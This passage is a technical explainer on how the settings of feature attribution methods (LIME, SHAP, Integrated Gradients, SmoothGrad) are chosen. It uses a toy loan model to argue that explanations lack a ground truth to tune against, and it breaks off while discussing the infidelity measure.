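# Choosing explainer settings when no ground-truth explanation exists

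## What an explainer's settings are

Feature attribution methods explain individual outputs of machine-learning models. Given a trained model and one input, they score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The scores depend partly on choices that the user must make before running the method.

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past cases. For example, a lender might have records of several thousand loans, showing what each borrower earned and owed and whether they repaid. A training program uses these records to find a function that predicts repayment well from facts about an applicant, called features. The lender then applies the function to new applicants and rejects those who score too low.

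The arithmetic below uses a toy version of the lender's model. The score is 50 + 0.5 × income − debt, with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and the pass mark is 50. An applicant who earns $30,000 and owes $20,000 scores 45, so the lender refuses the loan. This formula is simple enough that the applicant can see why. Models in use may combine dozens of features through thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and an applicant could not understand a refusal by reading the formula.

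An explainer is a method that takes a trained model and one input and returns an explanation of the model's output. An attribution is the score an explainer gives one feature for its part in one prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a credit model refuses Alice a loan, and the explainer ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the features that counted most. A setting is any choice the user must make before running the explainer, including the random seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random number generator.

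### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME needs no access to the model's formula, only the ability to run it. For the refused applicant, the program invents a few thousand other applicants by drawing incomes and debts at random, and runs each of them through the lender's model. It then gives each invented applicant a weight:

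$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the refused applicant, $z$ is an invented one, $D(x,z)$ is the distance between them, and $\sigma$ is the kernel width, which controls how far away an invented applicant can be and still carry much weight. With $\sigma = 1$, an invented applicant at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02. Doubling $\sigma$ raises those weights to 0.78 and 0.37.

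Last, the program looks for the linear function $g$ that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

$f(z)$ is the model's score for an invented applicant, and $g(z')$ is the linear function's score for the same applicant. $z'$ is a simplified description of $z$, such as a list of which words are present when $z$ is a text. $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity, which in the original paper rules out any $g$ that uses more than $K$ features. The coefficients of the best-fitting $g$ are the attributions.

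The toy lender's model is itself linear, so a plain fit recovers its slopes, 0.5 for income and −1 for debt, at any width. On a curved model the width matters, because a wide kernel yields something like the average slope over a large region and a narrow one the slope close to the applicant. (Notation varies. Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, write a single $kw$ where the original has $\sigma^2$, so a width from one paper is not a width in the other.)

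### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The features are the players. What they divide is the gap between this applicant's score and the average score over a set of reference applicants. Feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

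$F$ is the set of all features and $M$ is their number. $S$ is a combination of features without $i$, $|S|$ is its size, and $v(S)$ is the model's average score when only the features in $S$ have the applicant's own values. The bracket is therefore the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in score when it joins $S$. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, interpret the fraction in front of the bracket as the chance that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$ if the features arrive in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change in score when $i$ arrives, over all possible orders.

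A model that expects an income and a debt cannot run with one of them missing. SHAP fills the gap from a background dataset, a set of $K$ rows $b^{(1)}, \dots, b^{(K)}$, each describing one reference applicant:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\, b^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\bigr)$$

The features in $S$ keep the applicant's values $x_S$, the remaining features take the values in row $k$, and the program averages the model's output over the rows. Suppose the background applicants earn 40 and owe 10 on average, which gives an average score of 60. Substituting the refused applicant's income lowers the average to 55, and also substituting their debt lowers it to 45. The attributions are therefore −5 for income and −10 for debt, which add up to the gap of −15. Because this model is linear, substituting debt before income gives the same attributions.

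The number of combinations doubles with each added feature. Twelve features have 4,096 and thirty have more than a billion. Lundberg and Lee's answer, Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of combinations and recovers the attributions from a weighted linear regression. It resembles LIME, except that the user has no width to pick. The weight of a combination follows from the Shapley formula and depends only on its size:

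$$w(S) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|S|}\,|S|\,(M-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{M}{|S|}$ counts the combinations of that size. With twelve features, a combination of one feature weighs 252 times as much as a combination of six.

### Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one feature changes slightly, with the others held still. Gradients take little computation in a neural network, and the simplest attribution for a network is the gradient at the input, but it can fail badly. For example, an output might rise from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, then stay flat. When the feature is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the feature has raised the output by 1.

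Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this case to motivate Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(b + \alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The baseline $b$ is the reference input the method compares the prediction against, and $x_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of feature $i$ in the input and in the baseline. The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the fraction under the integral is the gradient for feature $i$ at that point on the line. In the flat-topped example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, so multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full change. In general, the attributions add up to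 $f(x) - f(b)$.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the difference in output, and raising $m$ if they do not.

With the average applicant as baseline, Integrated Gradients gives the toy lender's applicant the same −5 and −10 as SHAP. The two methods can differ on other models. Suppose a lender scores people by the smaller of two ratings, one for income and one for repayment record, and an applicant has ratings of 1 and 3 against a baseline of 0 and 0. Raising either rating alone leaves the score at 0, so the whole one-point increase is credited to whichever rating is raised second. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each rating ½. Integrated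 Gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the applicant, along which the income rating is always the smaller, so it gives income 1 and repayment record 0. The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, who call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

SmoothGrad has no baseline. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, noticed that the gradients of image classifiers fluctuate sharply between pictures that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to average the gradient over noisy copies of the input:

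$$\text{SG}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}$$

Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a fresh draw of random noise with standard deviation $s$, the noise level, and $n$ is the number of samples. Smilkov and colleagues judged the resulting pictures by eye. They preferred a noise level of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change once $n$ passed 50.

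### What each setting changes

The ridge penalty below comes from Visani and colleagues, and the SmoothGrad values come from the original SmoothGrad paper. All other values are the defaults in the documentation of the LIME and SHAP libraries and on the *Integrated Gradients* page of Captum, a widely used library of explainers for neural networks.

| Explainer | Setting | Usual value | What it changes |
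| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Kernel width | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | How fast a sampled point loses weight with distance |
| LIME | Number of samples | 5,000 | How many invented points the line has to fit |
| LIME | Sampling centre | Mean of the training data | Whether the points scatter around the average case or around the explained one |
| LIME | Distance measure | Euclidean | Which points count as near |
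| LIME | Binning | On, in quartiles | Whether the fit uses a value or only the quarter of the data it falls in |
| LIME | Features shown | 10 | How many features get a score |
| LIME | Ridge penalty | 1 | How hard the fit pulls all coefficients towards zero |
| SHAP | Background dataset | None; the user supplies it | The values that stand in for absent features |
| SHAP | Number of samples | 2 × features + 2,048 | How many feature combinations the regression uses |
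| SHAP | Link | Identity | The units in which the attributions add up |
| SHAP | Feature selection | 10 features | How many features can have a non-zero score |
| Integrated Gradients | Baseline | Zero for every feature | Where the straight line starts |
| Integrated Gradients | Steps | 50 | How many gradients go into the sum |
| Integrated Gradients | Integration rule | Gauss–Legendre | Where on the line the steps fall and how much each weighs |
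| Integrated Gradients | Target | None; the user names it | Which of the model's outputs the scores explain |
| SmoothGrad | Noise level | 10–20% of the input range | How far the noisy copies stray from the input |
| SmoothGrad | Sample number | 50 | How many noisy copies go into the average |
| LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad | Random seed | Unset | Which random draws the program happens to make |

Some of these settings do more than their names suggest. Captum's zero baseline compares the toy applicant with someone who has no income and no debt. The attributions become +15 for income and −20 for debt, so income now counts in the applicant's favour. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) notes that switching off LIME's binning changes a coefficient from a score in units of probability to a slope per standard deviation of the feature. The ridge penalty has the most effect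 at small kernel widths, where the weighted errors are tiny compared with it. Visani and colleagues argue for removing it because the sampled points lie exactly on the model's surface and contain no noise to guard against.

SHAP's link setting determines whether attributions add up in probabilities or in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability divided by its complement. Going from 0.50 to 0.59 adds 0.09 in probability, the same as going from 0.90 to 0.99, but in log-odds the first step is 0.36 and the second is 2.4. The feature-selection default is easy to miss because it changed with version 0.47 of the library. With twelve features, the default now allows at most ten non-zero scores, while earlier versions allowed all twelve.

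Researchers mix defaults with their own choices. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares several explainers at values close to those in the table, with 100 background rows for SHAP but only 20 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. According to *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025), 100 rows is common partly because the SHAP library prints a warning about slow runs above that number. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* departs further from the defaults. For a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000, it uses 1,500 combinations and 40 background rows, which requires 60,000 model runs per SHAP explanation, compared with 5,000 for LIME. It also turns off SHAP's feature selection and, in the main comparison, LIME's binning.

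### Fidelity and stability

Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the behaviour of the model it explains, by a stated measure. Visani and colleagues measure LIME's fidelity with R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the fitted line reproduces. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes measures that alter the features an explanation marks as important and record how much the model's output changes.

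Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the same explainer on the same model and input. *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) and *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) also use "stability" for a separate property, agreement between the explanations of similar inputs.

An explanation can be stable without being faithful to the model. A program that printed "income −5, debt −10" for every applicant to every lender would be perfectly stable, but its output would be wrong for almost any model. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) makes the same point about any explainer that always gives the same output.

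### How a predictive model gets its settings

The lender's model also had settings, which its builders fixed before training. If the model is a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the applicant, they had to choose the chain's maximum length. These settings are called hyperparameters, a word that the lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) applies to anything a person can control to affect learning.

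The usual way to choose is to keep some past cases out of training. The builders train one model for each candidate setting $\lambda$, run all of them on the held-out cases, which they call the validation set $V$, and keep the setting with the smallest average error:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} L\bigl(h_\lambda(x),\, y\bigr)$$

$h_\lambda$ is the model trained with setting $\lambda$, $y$ is what happened to the loan, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the prediction was (in the simplest case, 0 for right and 1 for wrong). If trees three, six and twelve questions deep misclassify 240, 190 and 260 of 1,600 held-out loans, the builders pick six. The loans have to be held out from training because a deep enough tree can memorise its training loans and predict them perfectly.

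*Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) adds two refinements. The first is cross-validation, in which the builders split the data into several parts, hold out each part in turn and average the results, so that the estimate depends less on any one split. The second is a test set, a third set of cases that played no part in choosing the model and is used to measure how good it is. Visani and colleagues divided the medical records of 14,407 people into three sets, using 64% to train a model of the risk of death, 16% to tune it and 20% to test it. Hwang and colleagues tuned their credit models by grid search, which tries every combination from a list of candidate values.

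All of this depends on $y$. The lender's files record whether each loan was repaid, but not how many points an applicant's debt really took off their score.

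## Why there is no correct explanation to tune toward

The missing entry in the lender's files looks like a gap that more work could fill. The lender owns the model, after all, and can run it on any applicant, real or invented, as often as it likes. But each run returns a score, and the number of points that debt took off is not a score. The argument that no correct value exists has three premises:

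1. Tuning a setting requires a target, a value that the result should match.
2. The model's outputs give no value for "how much did income matter" until someone picks a comparison (this income as opposed to what?) and a neighbourhood (over which other inputs?).
3. The comparison and the neighbourhood are themselves settings of the explainer.

If all three hold, any target already has settings built into it, and it cannot be used to choose those same settings.

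The argument depends mainly on the claim that a model's outputs cannot settle which explanation is correct. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. A model outputs 1 when a feature $X_1$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and it ignores a second feature $X_2$. Both features equal 2 in the input to be explained. Within less than 2 units of this input, the output never changes, so $X_1$ matters no more than $X_2$, but in a wider neighbourhood $X_1$ is the only feature that matters. Both statements are true, and running the model again could not favour either one. Rawal and colleagues conclude that tuning the neighbourhood's width would require knowing in advance what explanation to expect.

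The comparison matters just as much, since a new baseline changed the attribution for the toy applicant's income from negative to positive. Sarpong and Commey therefore think that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually ill-posed. The question lacks what statisticians call an estimand, the quantity a study sets out to estimate. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the estimands of common interpretability methods. For feature attribution, it lists either local sensitivity or a contribution relative to a baseline or perturbation distribution that the analyst defines.

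Even explainers that seem to have no settings depend on a choice, so they are not exceptions to the third premise. The plain gradient has no baseline or width, but using it means choosing a neighbourhood of vanishing size, and in the example above it gives both features a score of zero. Shapley values are a stronger candidate for an exception, because a short list of fairness conditions leaves only one way to divide the payoff, but only once $v(S)$ is fixed. Sarpong and Commey call $v$ often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. An analyst can fill in absent features from reference rows regardless of the features that are present, as the SHAP formula given earlier does, or average only over cases that share the present features' values. In general, the two methods agree only when the features are independent, which income and debt are not.

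The
easiest premise to challenge is that tuning needs a correct explanation as its target, since a user could tune towards a quality score instead. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) consider automatic tuning impossible for explanations because no single measure captures an explanation's overall quality. This does not rule out a score that is good enough for a specific purpose.

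An explanation can still be right or wrong once someone has chosen a reference point, just as a surveyor can be right or wrong about a hill's height once someone has chosen the level to measure from. The lack of a single correct explanation therefore doesn't make all explanations equally good.

### Eight explainers as local approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, gave the argument a mathematical form. They showed that eight common explainers all do the same thing, which is to fit a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ around the input $x_0$:

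$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Z}\; \ell(f, g, x_0, \xi)$$

$G$ is the class of simple functions, here the linear ones. $\xi$ is a random change to the input, and its distribution $Z$ is the neighbourhood. The loss $\ell$ measures how far $f$ and $g$ disagree at the changed input. The explainers differ only in $Z$ and $\ell$:

| Explainer | How it changes the input | What the linear function has to match |
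| --- | --- | --- |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | The model's outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | The model's gradients |
| Plain gradient | Adds Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | The model's gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the input by a random number between 0 and 1 | The model's gradients |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the input by a number approaching 1 | The model's gradients |
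| LIME | Sets random features to zero, with more weight on small changes | The model's outputs |
| Kernel SHAP | Sets random features to zero, with Shapley weights | The model's outputs |
| Occlusion | Sets one feature at a time to zero | The change in output |

SmoothGrad shows how the proof goes. With gradients as the thing to match, the task is to find the slopes $w$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \bigl\| \nabla f(x_0 + \xi_k) - w \bigr\|^2$$

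The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest total squared distance to them, so $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is the definition of SmoothGrad. For Integrated Gradients, the same step gives the average gradient along the line from zero to $x_0$, multiplied by $x_0$. Han and colleagues write these cases with a baseline of zero, and the neighbourhood would change with a different baseline. They also compared their versions with existing implementations on 100 inputs, and the matching pairs gave very similar explanations.

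The result does not cover DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a network by special rules, because these explainers can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues then proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for explanations. It uses the distance between the model and the class of simple functions:

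$$d(f, G) = \min_{g \in G}\; \max_{x}\; \ell(f, g, x)$$

Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case error, over all possible inputs, that any simple function in $G$ can achieve in approximating $f$. Suppose an explanation $g^*$ has a loss of at most $\varepsilon$ throughout some neighbourhood $Z_1$ of $x_0$. By the theorem, there is always another neighbourhood $Z_2$ of $x_0$ in which the loss of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f, G)$. The loss must be zero exactly when $f$ and $g$ agree throughout the neighbourhood, but the theorem holds for any kind of model, any class $G$ and any shape of $Z_1$.

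To construct the bad neighbourhood, the proof takes the input $x_{\text{adv}}$ at which $g^*$ has its largest error and defines $Z_2$ as the straight line from $x_0$ to that input. The largest loss on the line is then the worst error of $g^*$ over all inputs. Since $g^*$ belongs to $G$, this error is at least $d(f, G)$, the smallest worst error in $G$.

For example, let $f(x) = x^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, approximate it with straight lines, and use the absolute difference as the loss. Over the whole interval, the line $x - \tfrac{1}{8}$ has the smallest maximum error, 0.125. An explanation at $x_0 = 0.5$ might be the tangent, $x - \tfrac{1}{4}$. Its error is at most 0.01 within 0.1 of $x_0$, but grows to 0.25 at $x = 1$.

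On its own, this theorem is fairly weak. The bad neighbourhood may have to extend to an input so remote that nobody would expect a local explanation to hold there, and the theorem does not show that two sensible neighbourhoods ever yield different explanations. When the model is itself linear, $d(f, G)$ is zero and the theorem is vacuous. Han and colleagues draw a more useful conclusion from their framework as a whole, which is that no best explanation exists until someone names a neighbourhood. The best explanation is then whatever the corresponding version of the formula returns.

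Han and colleagues suggest choosing explainers that recover the model exactly when the model is simple enough. On a linear model with continuous features, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient pass this test because they return the slopes, while Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP return each slope multiplied by the feature's value. The rule is reasonable if the user wants slopes. It doesn't determine the neighbourhood, though, and the paper tells users to pick the one most suitable in context.

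### Models whose true importances are known

Researchers often test explainers on models they understand completely. If the true importances in such a model are known, a user could tune the settings on it and then use them on the real model.

In *Developing a Fidelity Evaluation Approach for Interpretable Machine Learning*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) use a decision tree and count a feature as truly relevant to a patient's prediction if the tree tests it on the way to that prediction. In their example, the relevant features are the patient's glucose level and number of pregnancies. They then check how many of the relevant features the explainer ranks highly, and how many of its top features are relevant. They read the relevant features directly from the tree, so they need no baseline. But this doesn't show how much each feature contributed, so it can't distinguish between two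 settings that rank the same features highly and divide the credit differently.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do measure how much each feature matters. They trained a neural network on about four million rows of data with three features, each ranging from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. They define a feature's true importance as the change in the network's output when that feature falls by one step. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the true importances, the plain gradient scored 0.980, Integrated Gradients 0.642, Kernel SHAP 0.601 and LIME 0.560.

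Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance as the change in output when the feature drops by a very small step. That change is nearly proportional to the gradient, so the gradient was almost bound to score best. Integrated Gradients used a baseline of zero, so it measured the effect of a much larger drop. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues count it as an advantage that their definition needs no external baseline, but the value one step down serves as a baseline. If they had defined importance as the change in output when a feature drops to zero, occlusion would have matched the truth by definition.

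The comparison is less arbitrary in the image tests. They use FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic bird pictures in which a program can remove a wing or a beak and show the background behind it. The training pictures include birds with missing parts, so the model has learned what a missing part looks like, whereas there is no equally natural way to remove the income from a loan application.

Other benchmarks derive the correct explanation from the data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds that carry no information about the shape, and treats the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. This assumes that the trained network uses the whole shape, but it might use only a corner. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) warn in *XAI-Units* that ground truth derived from synthetic data may not match an imperfectly trained model. *xplainfi*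 (2026), which presents software for measuring feature importance, distinguishes three things an analysis can be about: one fitted model, the training procedure, and the process that produced the data. An explanation of Alice's refusal is about the fitted model, so a benchmark based on the data can mark it wrong for reporting the model's own mistakes.

Human annotation has the same weakness and some others. Tětková and colleagues asked an annotator to highlight the signs of disease or damage in pictures of barley grains. When a grain had lost part of its skin, the researchers could not say whether the correct region was the bare patch or its border. Some diseases make the whole grain look unhealthy. The researchers kept only pictures with an obvious annotation, but even in those, the network may have relied on something no expert would notice.

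These tests are good at catching plain errors. Lee and colleagues avoid imperfect training by writing each network's weights by hand, so that it has one known behaviour. In one network, some inputs add the same amount to every class and so cannot affect the predicted probabilities. An explainer that credits those inputs with part of a predicted probability is probably wrong, whatever the baseline, unless it fills in absent features from correlated ones, which can give credit to a feature the model ignores. They used such tests to find that a popular library's code did not match its specification.

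Using a winning setting on another model is much harder to justify. Another of the handcrafted networks depends on a feature being zero, as a heart-risk model would depend on a heart rate of zero. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline must give that feature a score of zero, because it multiplies by the feature's distance from the baseline. The same baseline does not cause this problem in a network where zero means that nothing is there. Velmurugan and colleagues state that high fidelity on a simple transparent model does not imply high fidelity on a complex one. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic tables, found that no explainer was best under all conditions. In tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, the gradient had the best similarity score on tables, while RISE, which hides random parts of the input, had the best score on time series. To transfer a setting, a user would need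 to know that the real model resembles the test model in the respects that matter, and with that knowledge they would have less need of an explainer.

### Question-defining and error-controlling settings

The argument so far concerns the comparison and the neighbourhood. Many settings fix neither. The target quantity is the exact number an explainer would return with unlimited computation, once the baseline and neighbourhood are fixed. A question-defining setting changes the target quantity. An error-controlling setting changes only how closely the explainer approximates it. In symbols, the attribution a user sees is

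$$\hat{\phi} = \phi(q) + e(q, c, r)$$

where $q$ stands for the question-defining settings, $c$ for the amount of computation and $r$ for the random seed. The error $e$ shrinks towards zero as $c$ grows. In a predictive model there would also be a gap between $\phi(q)$ and the truth, which the builders could reduce by choosing a better $q$. Here there is no such gap to measure.

| Setting | Kind | With unlimited computation |
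| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | Question-defining | Different baselines still give different attributions |
| Kernel width | Question-defining | The fitted line still describes a region of that size |
| Noise level | Question-defining | The average gradient still covers a region of that size |
| Number of samples | Error-controlling | The attributions settle |
| Integration steps | Error-controlling | The sum becomes the integral |
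| Random seed | Error-controlling | Every seed gives the same attributions |

SmoothGrad's noise level is the easiest setting to misclassify, because its name suggests a technical nuisance. For $f(x) = x^3$, the gradient at $x = 1$ is 3. With noise of standard deviation $s$, the average gradient converges to $3 + 3s^2$ as the program draws more noisy copies, which is 3.03 for $s = 0.1$ and 6 for $s = 1$.

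A setting can also affect both parts of the equation. Narrowing LIME's kernel changes the target quantity. It also increases the random error because fewer of the sampled points carry any weight. The seed affects only the error, and fixing it makes every rerun repeat the same error without reducing it.

*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) illustrates both kinds of setting in an explainer that hides random parts of an image. As the number of masks grew, the maps from three different seeds converged. Mask resolution was the other kind of setting. Telling similar classes apart required finer masks, and adding more coarse ones would not supply the detail.

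Settings that control error can be tuned in something like the ordinary way. A user can double the number of samples and see whether the attributions change. Han and colleagues suggest that LIME's users also treat the sampled points as a data set and hold some out to check the fit. As far as they know, no implementation of LIME does this, so the fitted line can overfit a small sample.

### The small background sample

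SHAP's background dataset does not fit neatly into the table. Suppose the lender has 40,000 past applicants and uses 100 of them as background rows. If the lender wants to compare against past applicants in general, the 100 rows are a sample, and the number of rows is an error-controlling setting. The Shapley formula is linear in $v$, so the attribution from 100 rows is the average of 100 attributions, each computed against one row. If those single-row attributions for debt have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average from 100 randomly drawn rows has a standard error of 2 points, and 400 rows would reduce it to 1.

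If the 100 rows are the intended comparison, for example all the applicants a particular branch approved last month, there is no sampling error, and adding rows would change the question. The program runs identically whether the rows are a sample or the whole comparison group, so only the analyst's stated purpose can settle which they are. In practice, they are a sample if the analyst would accept a different 100 rows drawn in the same way.

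The way of drawing the rows matters too. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* used 100 rows throughout. For SHAP, it drew them at random on five datasets, and on the other five it used k-means, which replaces the data with cluster centres. A cluster centre may describe an applicant who never existed, and the model's output there is generally not its average output over the cluster. In their time-series tests, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues built the background from class centroids and balanced the classes. They did this to save computation and acknowledge that it may have made the background less representative, which treats the choice as a source of error. But balancing the classes also changes the population used for comparison, and more computation would not undo that.

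### How researchers choose settings in practice

In recent papers, the most common sources for a setting are a library's defaults, an earlier paper and the researcher's own judgment. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran LIME and Kernel SHAP on time series with the default settings for tabular data, and took another explainer's settings from the paper that introduced it. For tabular data, they reused the LIME and Kernel SHAP settings from their image tests, including a kernel width of 0.25. *Distance Explainer* uses default values that gave "decent results" and notes that other situations may need tuning.

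In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) studied whether training an image classifier to produce better-looking explanations changes what it relies on. They are unusually open about how they chose their settings. For the weight of the extra training objective, they tried five values with five random seeds each and chose among them by accuracy. For the explainers, they inspected representative examples by hand and deliberately did not optimise any metric. They settled on a zero baseline and 64 steps for Integrated Gradients, and 64 noisy copies for SmoothGrad. We would expect this difference in method from the argument above, because accuracy gave them a target for the training weight and they had nothing comparable for the noise level. They could, however, have checked the step count by adding steps.

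Researchers often give less attention to the settings of competing methods than to those of the method they propose. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) derives rules for setting its own method from an empirical analysis. It runs Integrated Gradients with 10 steps, fewer than the method's inventors recommend, and SHAP with 10 random orders of removing features. It also uses the data origin as the baseline for Integrated Gradients but the data mean for occlusion, so part of any difference between their results comes from the different baselines.

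The one merit of default settings is that nobody picked them after seeing the explanation. They can still fail on unfamiliar data. Tětková and colleagues found that published settings did not work on images unlike those in the original papers, such as the barley grains they studied.

Practitioners seem to have even looser habits than those found in research papers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use explainers at work, and 21 had often seen two explainers disagree about the same prediction. In a follow-up study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study compared explainers rather than settings of one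 explainer, but according to Han and colleagues, changing the explainer largely means changing the neighbourhood, so there is little reason to expect better rules for choosing a kernel width.

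## Whether a quality score can choose the settings

One rule those data scientists could have used is to score each explanation and keep the best one. The same rule can choose a setting. The user runs the explainer at every candidate setting $q$, measures some property of each explanation $e_q$ with a score $Q$, and keeps the setting with the highest score:

$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; Q\bigl(f,\, x,\, e_q\bigr)$$

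Choosing settings by a quality score $Q$ is like tuning a predictive model, with $Q$ in place of the error on held-out cases. LIME's R² or a measure of stability could serve as $Q$. The most popular scores measure fidelity, often called faithfulness in the literature, by altering the input and recording how the model's output changes.

### A deletion test, step by step

If a feature mattered to an output, removing it should change the output a lot. Suppose an image classifier gives a handwritten digit a high probability of being a seven, and an explainer has scored every pixel. A deletion test then goes as follows:

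1. Rank the pixels by attribution, highest first.
2. Cut the ranking into $K$ groups of equal size, $S_1, \dots, S_K$.
3. Replace the pixels in $S_1$ with something uninformative, such as random noise, and run the model on the altered image.
4. Replace $S_2$ as well and run the model again, continuing until nothing of the original image remains.
5. Plot the probability of "seven" after each step and take the area under the curve.

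Dividing by the number of steps gives

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\text{seven}}\bigl(x \text{ with } S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_k \text{ replaced}\bigr)$$

A lower area indicates a better ranking. For example, if removing four groups of pixels in ranked order lowers the probability to 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.175. A ranking that puts unimportant pixels first might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, an area of 0.525.

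An insertion test starts from an uninformative image and adds the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area is better. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, pair it with a deletion test that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first. They show that the two areas add up to one if both tests use the same replacement for missing pixels, so the second test adds no information. In practice the replacements usually differ, with zeros for deletion and a blurred copy of the image for insertion.

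If a good area makes an explanation good, a program can optimise the area directly. Møller and colleagues trained a neural network to do this. Its rankings beat those of existing explainers on these tests and did well on several other measures. The researchers acknowledge that this approach assumes that faithfulness, as the curves define it, is desirable.

Even a ranking with the best possible area may not give the best set of features at every size. For example, income might be the single feature that best restores a model's output, while the best pair is debt and repayment record. A ranking that puts income first can't also have that pair as its top two. Møller and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the best set of $n$ features is always contained in the best set of $n+1$.

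Other tests use the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses the Faithfulness Estimate, which compares the attributions with the changes in prediction when features are perturbed, on a scale from −1 to 1.

### The test has settings too

The toy lender's applicant earns 30, owes 20 and scores 45. The two features can be ranked in only two ways. The lender refused the application, so the better ranking is the one that raises the score faster as the test replaces the applicant's values.

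| Replacement values | Score when debt goes first | Score when income goes first | Better ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant: earns 40, owes 10 | 45, 55, 60 | 45, 50, 60 | Debt first |
| Typical approved applicant: earns 80, owes 15 | 45, 50, 75 | 45, 70, 75 | Income first |

The replacement values are themselves a baseline. A user who chose SHAP's background dataset with this test would first have to choose and justify the test's own baseline. A second test to justify that choice would also have settings, which is the regress objection to choosing settings by score.

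For some scores the circle closes exactly. Infidelity, a popular measure, takes a random change $I$ to the input and compares the change in output that the attributions $\phi$ predict with the one that occurs:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Bigl[\bigl(I^\top \phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

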